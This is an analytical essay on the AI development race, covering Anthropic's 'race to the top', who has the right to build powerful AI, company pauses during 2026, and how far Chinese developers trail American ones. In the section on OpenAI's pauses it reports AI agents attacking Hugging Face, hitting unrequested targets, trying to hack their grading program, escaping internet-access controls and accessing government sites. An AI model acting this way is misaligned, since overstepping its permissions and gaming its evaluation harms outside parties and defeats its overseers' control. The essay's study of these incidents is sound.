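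Anthropic's main reply to the charge is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In a second essay on pacing, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He says he sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

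Amodei's own account is plausible, but rivals may have had other reasons to change. Mowshowitz wonders whether some candidates praise a practice only to fit in. The method also seems likely to favour practices that recruits can see and that cost rivals little. A company might publish a safety report to attract engineers but refuse to delay a profitable product by six months. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access promised.

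He also objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence at the same time, which encourages its rivals to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race.

Whether a new competitor helps depends heavily on what it does to the others. In the five-year example, the group's system was worth 0.63 if it built now, and a rival's victory was worth 0.3. Suppose that entering the race gives the group a one in three chance of finishing first:

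| Effect of entering | Worth of a rival's victory | Expected outcome if the group's system is worth 0.63 | Expected outcome if it is worth only 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy the group's precautions | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Rivals carry on as before | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Rivals hurry and cut precautions | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

If the group stays out, the outcome is worth 0.30. A group that has judged itself correctly improves on that slightly by entering, even if its entry makes the rivals much more reckless. A group that has overrated itself makes the outcome worse in that case, and it will not know this when it decides to enter.

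If rivals copy the group, a rival's victory is worth 0.45, so entering is worthwhile even for a group that never wins. Mowshowitz notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can race to the top from second place. A company that influences others by example needs to be good enough to attract talented people and to make rivals care what it does, but it has less need to push the frontier forward. The race to the top is therefore a stronger argument for staying close behind the leader than for finishing first.

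### Good intentions and the right to decide

Even if the group is correct that its system would be safer and kinder than any other, it could still lack the right to build it on behalf of people who haven't agreed. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation should own OpenAI's technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide", and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By November the founders had a different board in mind. The original five might have decided well, but the rest of the world would have had no part in choosing them and no obvious way to remove them.

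In his paper on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky tried to deal with this problem by giving builders professional duties. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and said they should avoid undue influence and act as they would want another person to act in their position. He disliked giving wiser and kinder people more weight, and said that builders who chose the criteria for wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. He also wrote that it takes courage to refrain from taking over the world when doing so seems like a good idea.

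He also criticised people who admit that they might be mistaken and then carry on as planned. A builder who takes the possibility of error seriously should design safeguards and plans for recovery. The same applies to the careful group, because admitting that it could be wrong does little good unless somebody else can stop it.

These duties limit how builders use their position, but they don't justify taking it. Yudkowsky held that when one person tries to help another, the matter should be settled if the person being helped says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." He would not believe a politician who claimed to serve a man's deeper wishes while the man protested. He thought different precautions applied to a powerful AI system, but some people still decide to build one on behalf of others, many of whom may protest.

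In September 2026, critics raised the same objection to Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that company heads should not set the pace or write their own rules. He says that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

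Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators could restrain a company that lets them in voluntarily. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf expects evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them to apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them well, they are no longer independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

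Amodei partly agrees. He says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants laws that require risk assessments and independent audits. He and Karpf still disagree, mainly about how much influence the companies should have over those laws. People can think a company head has good judgement and still want the power to overrule him, so Karpf's case is strong here even if Amodei is honest and right about AI.

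After the trial over OpenAI's founding, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* that AI's future still depended on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". If those figures agreed to decide together, they would reduce the unilateralist's curse but could also become more powerful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mafia cartel in their 2013 paper, where society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate.

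Governments have a better claim to decide, but each represents only its own people. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone simply follows national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

Supporters of the careful group can reply that its rivals haven't asked permission either. If nobody may build without consent, that is a reason to stop all the developers, and the less careful ones have no better right to proceed. Even the best surgeon in the country may not operate on a patient who refuses. If a worse surgeon is going to operate anyway and the better one can't prevent it, the patient may well prefer the better one, but she should ask him first unless there is no time.

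A careful group can also ask people whether they want it to compete if others are going to build anyway. This is a much narrower question than what a powerful AI system should value. A legislature's answer would leave out everyone in other countries, but the decision would no longer belong only to people who already believe they should build.

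## What AI developers have done when caution cost them time

So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to build a system and when to hold one back. Several have given up time that a rival could use, usually weeks or months, which suggests that competition leaves some room for caution. Two have also written down how a rival's behaviour could change what they promise.

### Google's chatbot and the first Claude

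In May 2021, Google presented LaMDA, a system that could hold a fluent conversation, but didn't let the public talk to it. Executives worried about false or offensive answers, and a search company has more to lose from false answers than a start-up does. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind Google's chatbots, had wanted to release one, and they left that year to found Character.AI.

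OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". It later reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March 2023, 22 months after Google presented its language model LaMDA.

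Google's chatbots still made things up when the company stopped waiting in March 2023, so it was ChatGPT that prompted the release. This fits the race models, in which a leader drops precautions when a rival is close. But Google had waited mostly to protect its reputation and its search business, so the case is weaker evidence of how a group that fears a catastrophe would act.

Anthropic trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By its own account, it delayed the release by about six months, partly to avoid setting off a race. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, only users Anthropic had approved could use the first Claude, and the general public had to wait for Claude 2 in July 2023.

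Anthropic explained in March 2023 that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. This reason is sensible, since keeping an unusually capable system private may avoid alarming rivals only until somebody else releases a similar one. Still, Anthropic's delay, like Google's, ended when a competitor acted. Anthropic lost the chance to have the first famous chatbot, though nobody knows how well an earlier Claude would have done. The rush that followed ChatGPT may have started a few months later because Anthropic waited.

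OpenAI delayed a release in July 2025 for a different reason. It had planned to publish an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that this was the model's second delay. A company can't recall weights that people have copied, so waiting was worth more here than with a product it could withdraw, such as a chatbot on its website. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a large open-weight model the same week, and OpenAI published its model less than four weeks later. The delay probably did OpenAI little harm, since it earned its money from models that it didn't give away.

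### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on what safeguards dangerous systems need. It added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger really had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

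A reasonable argument for the clause is that refusing dangerous requests protects the public less when people can get the same help from a rival's system. But other companies can use that argument too. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, and a third company could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk.

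Anthropic said in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Semafor reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

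According to a Fudan University summary of what appears to be a later Anthropic report, a laboratory that stopped while its competitors carried on would fall behind without making anyone much safer. On this reasoning, which makes premise 2 company policy, a pause should cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries at once, and each should be able to verify that the others have stopped.

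A developer with no lead may be right not to stop, but the change weakens whatever effect Anthropic's promise had on rivals, because a commitment can make them more careful only if they believe it. The promise lasted 29 months. Anthropic itself decided when the promise had become too burdensome, and under the new policy it will also judge whether its own lead is significant.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

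In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its ability to find software weaknesses could help attackers as well as defenders. The restriction gave defenders time to fix some of those weaknesses. It did not slow Anthropic's research, and the company had a successor, Mythos 5, by June. A restricted release can therefore reduce misuse, but it is a poor example of a developer giving up the competition to build more capable models.

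By July, many people in the industry wanted a way to slow down together. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. A later copy has 1,386 names. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

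OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The AI Daily Brief lists the complaints that followed, which were that the companies wanted rules that suited them, were showing off their virtue, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last complaint is the most awkward for the signatories. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could reply that it would lose by stopping alone, but the signatories had asked for tools to slow down later and had not said when they would use them.

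The letter may have helped in another way. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In an assurance game, such knowledge can be enough to stop a race. After July, the leaders of several companies could no longer claim not to know what their rivals' senior researchers thought.

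#### OpenAI pauses twice

That same month, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. He thought a more capable swarm with aims as badly wrong as these could have caused catastrophic damage.

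OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. For the models it was preparing to release, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

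Other companies also delayed work that summer. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside systems during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. He evidently saw the delay as part of running a company, as most manufacturers would if a product failed its tests.

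OpenAI's next pause, in late September, was broader. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent found a gap in the controls on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* lists this breach with several others, including unauthorised access to government websites, and reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has not published a figure for that disadvantage. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in the same week that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

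Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how long the September pause lasted. When the company mentioned it on 30 November, more than nine weeks later, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

Rivals did not wait for OpenAI:

| Months in 2026 | What developers held back | What developers released |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; Anthropic paused some of its own | xAI's Grok 4.6; an experimental model from DeepSeek |
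| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for a limited group |
| November | Anthropic put off its next pretraining run and some releases | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models while calling for slower development, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The releases show that neither company stopped competing. They don't prove that the companies' pauses were empty, since a company can sell a finished model while it delays the next one.

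Google's behaviour is harder to interpret. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a few days after OpenAI's pause, but at first gave only a few users access. After Anthropic published its share prospectus in October, Mowshowitz noted that Argon was still in its evaluation period. So Google used the pause to announce a new model but did not rush to release it to everyone.

### Anthropic's six weeks

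Anthropic's delay that autumn is the closest any developer has yet come to slowing down by choice. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, so delaying it delays every later stage. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve "the quality of its alignment" and to protect the model's weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei was willing to wait longer if the work had not gone well enough by January.

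Anthropic had other work for its staff during the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These 100-plus employees were roughly 2% of its workforce, which was about 5,300 at the end of September, but probably a larger share of the people who make its models more capable. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

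A six-week delay in pretraining sets a developer back by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for part of the lost time. Customers could still buy Anthropic's existing models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company had announced two new models on 9 November, although it also postponed the general release of some others and limited its own staff's use of one while testing continued.

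Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But in September he had written that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

Amodei also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its rivals must wait too.

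#### What Anthropic told investors

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The company had to disclose risks to its profits in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in November 2026. It warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors' and affect its revenue growth.

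The version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October already disclosed a delay in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). This is probably the delay that Amodei announced in an essay five weeks later, though the descriptions match too loosely to be sure. If it is, Anthropic had decided on the delay before the essay and then presented it as a first step towards the rules he was proposing. If not, the company delayed training twice in one autumn. Either way, the prospectus is better evidence than a blog post, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus.

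The prospectus also helps to explain why such delays are short. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said that new models drove its customers' use and therefore its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also reports that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

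Much of Anthropic's spending continues whether or not it trains anything. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that would be between $5 billion and $7 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can use those computers to serve customers while it waits, so the delay cost far less than that, but it could not afford to leave them idle for long. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash.

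Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force it to hurry. Mowshowitz describes a special share that gives the founders, voting together, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The directors must also weigh the company's public purpose against its investors' interests. The founders can therefore slow the company down over other shareholders' objections, as long as it has enough money to keep operating.

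Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. It will admit outside evaluators, but any other measures have to apply to the whole industry. He also takes recursive self-improvement to be its central business plan, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That plan is hard to reconcile with Amodei's fear of the same process, unless Anthropic can approach it more slowly and still get there first. David Hsu of the Wharton School similarly complained in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

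Prospectuses usually list even unlikely risks, so the warnings alone don't show that Anthropic expects to lose much by being cautious. Its investors didn't seem alarmed. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times, the shares were up 8% at $99 as news of the delay came out. They may have risen for unrelated reasons, but investors would probably have reacted differently if they had expected Anthropic to lose its position because of a six-week delay.

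### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to control it, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do together. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If he is right, waiting is more useful now, because researchers can spend the time studying models that are capable enough to learn from.

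"Pacing" in his sense means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says that progress will continue to be rapid but that companies must deliberately accept a slower pace than they could manage. He thought the delay was well worth it, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI had begun to write what he called safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs, explaining why it believes each run will be safe. Altman said that older policies, including Preparedness Frameworks, had focused on releasing finished models and given too little attention to how companies develop them.

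Amodei and Altman differed over what companies can do without the government. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. Altman thought companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from that law. He has a point about measures a company can take alone, such as safety cases or longer tests. But an agreement among competitors on how fast to develop AI would be much harder to defend in court without a government's backing.

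By 30 November, Amodei had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under his proposal, regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. These powers would apply before a model is sold, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage.

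Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Besides his earlier points about authoritarian states and the benefits of AI, he argued that developers can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in his thezvi article on the essay, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his only real objection is to stopping alone; otherwise, he is relying on the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety, and the argument about rivals adds little.

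Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. They wanted to limit how much more intelligent than people an AI system could become. Companies would relax the limits as they gained confidence in their safety techniques, but they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new level of capability. Shared standards would keep more cautious companies from losing out. As Webtekno points out, though, Altman and Brockman didn't propose a way to enforce the plan and left governments out.

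They would also need a way to measure intelligence that works across companies. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning for longer. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still have a much more capable system. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had discussed three pacing proposals with his staff. It predicted that OpenAI would find it even harder to get every leading developer to agree on one.

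#### The White House accord and the state of the law

On 29 September 2026, six of the largest companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was the only document all six had signed, and it was weaker than either proposal. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It lets each company decide how fast to develop AI, so the pauses that autumn neither broke it nor resulted from it.

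Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to accepting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already done. Outsiders can use these recommendations to criticise the companies, but a company that ignored them would face embarrassment at most.

States have gone further than the federal government. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a New York law with similar aims takes effect in January 2027. Mowshowitz doubts that such documents can achieve much. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He expects that a company with worse intentions could write an impressive risk report without changing what it does.

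In Congress, the argument is partly about whether a federal law should replace the states' rules. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to be stricter in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they complied. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. In early December, though, the speed limits were still a proposal, and a company that wanted to slow down could not know whether its rivals would ever have to do the same.

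### Why a company might slow down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without waiting for a promise from anyone else, which no developer would have done in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Gao's statement that nobody would stop unilaterally proved wrong within weeks, at least if a short and partial stop counts.

But a short delay is cheap even for a developer that accepts the whole argument for not waiting. Take the five-year example again, with rivals finishing at a rate of 0.2 a year. By the rough rule given there, a full year's wait has to add about 0.07 to the value of the group's system. Six weeks has to add less than 0.01, which the group would achieve by raising its chance of avoiding disaster from 70% to 71%. A developer with useful safety work to do should therefore sometimes take six weeks, and Anthropic's delay doesn't show that it would take a year. (The sum changes if a rival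 is only weeks behind and certain to finish, because the delay could then cost the whole lead.)

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new regulations and angry customers. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A pause after an accident shows that companies respond to dangers that could hurt them, which is encouraging, but the main concern in the race models is harm that falls on everybody else.

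Anthropic had no such accident to respond to in November, so its delay is better evidence of restraint. But protecting its weights from theft is also in its commercial interest, because a rival that steals a finished model catches up immediately. Six weeks spent preventing that could preserve a lead of many months. Commercial interest explains the alignment work less well, though that work can also make a better product.

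Critics see a further motive in the requests for regulation. A company that has already slowed down gains if the law makes its competitors slow down too, and one with thousands of staff can handle audits that would overwhelm a small rival. The November essay was also Amodei's first major piece since the share sale, when Anthropic had a particular interest in looking responsible. None of this makes the proposals bad. Support for a rule that binds everyone is little evidence of a company's motives, because a selfish company and a public-spirited one could both want it.

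Almost every date in this history comes from the company concerned. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training schedule, so they can't tell how much of the delay was deliberate. Software projects often run late, and safety is a more attractive explanation than most. But Anthropic also moved staff and included a warning in its prospectus, so it is unlikely to have invented the delay entirely. Evaluators inside the company could settle the matter if they had seen the plans beforehand, but their access is still limited, partly because of trade secrets, according to Mowshowitz.

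These companies were all waiting for better security, more tests or a safer model. None waited for people to agree on what a very powerful system should aim at, although a disagreement that autumn gave them a reason to. Lotz describes reports that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea, and Altman and Brockman said they strongly disagreed with the idea too. When Amodei listed what Anthropic had to finish before training could begin in January, he named security and alignment but not settling that disagreement.

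## Whether rivals keep pace when the leaders slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic paused for weeks, too short a time to show what their rivals would do during a year-long pause. Some rivals get part of their speed from following the leaders and might slow down if they had nobody to follow, whereas under Premise 2 they would keep building at the same speed. A group deciding whether to wait therefore needs to know how far ahead the leaders are and how much of their rivals' progress depends on following them.

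### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until another model overtook it in February 2024. Since then, the lead has changed 17 times, and the typical model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company's lead can last longer, because a model can lose first place to a newer one from the same company.

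The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average, and never less than four or more than 14. It also found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two figures describe many of the same developers. The second figure is smaller partly because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag was six months.

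The average gap in that period was 8 points. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Developers release models in steps, which makes any lag hard to measure. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure it. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 150 in January and another scoring 160 in July, and the follower releases one scoring 155 in September. The lag is eight months if counted from the leader's last model that the follower has beaten, two months if counted from the first it hasn't, and five months if counted from April, when a straight line between the leader's scores reaches 155.

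Other measurements compare scores instead of time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. That conclusion relied on a 2.7% difference in scores, which War on the Rocks traces to Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Users with ordinary questions may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal in research or hacking. A joint US-UK government assessment put Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to a Council on Foreign Relations discussion.

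The lag may also have changed during 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two or three months. By late November, though, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested the gap could grow to nine months.

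All these estimates probably understate the American lead, because they leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Followers also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because they tune their models to the public ones.

### What followers take from the leader

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI developers if American developers slowed down. The newsletter uses the cycling term *drafting* for the ways in which Chinese developers benefit from following American ones, because a cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort.

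The best-documented way for AI developers to benefit from a leader's progress is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had reported that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

Distillation saves followers some of the most expensive work. American companies spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, but a follower can train on a stronger model's answers without running all the attempts that produced them. In a test described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model's mathematics score rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a much stronger one.

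Followers also save money by copying methods that already work. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. In seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. ChinaTalk notes that a developer willing to wait a few months can buy specialised training data for far less than the first buyer paid.

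Hiring helps the companies that can attract researchers, and so far those have mostly been the leaders. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Stealing a model's weights could help a follower most of all.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It finds a weaker case for copying the leaders' methods as a way to keep up, because leaders can copy followers too.

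Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation harder, which gives some idea of how much their rivals depend on it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. In November, the Chinese developer Z.ai missed its planned date for a new flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed these safeguards (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). This is weak evidence because the source is anonymous and new American restrictions on computing power took effect the same month. Distillers may also find ways around the safeguards. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the actions it takes, and ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese developers have relied most on the leaders' models.

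### How much of China's progress depends on following

ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the United States so closely. Most of this comes from an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, reduces this lead by 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

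A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months if all doublings are worth the same. Winning back 6.5 months is then equivalent to having four times the computing power, which agrees with Epoch's guess of several times but less than ten.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of 16 between American and Chinese computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would put the United States 7.8 months ahead. Computing power would then explain nearly the whole measured gap, and following the leaders would save Chinese developers only about a month. They would progress almost as fast if the Americans stopped, as premise 2 predicts.

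The ratio of 16 is the better guide to the companies now at the frontier, because the national figures include chips used for other work. But the fact that two estimates add up to the right gap is not strong evidence that either is correct, especially when the Institute for Progress had so little data on distillation. ChinaTalk thinks following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of following.

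### Limits on computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk's first scenario is a slowdown in which American companies accept limits on their computing power or on using AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability requires multiplying the computing power. A company that gives up half its chips therefore loses much less than half its progress.

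The 3.25 months per doubling gives a rough idea of the cost:

| Computing power American laboratories give up | Remaining advantage | Lead without followers drafting | Lead if drafting wins back half | Lead if drafting wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 |

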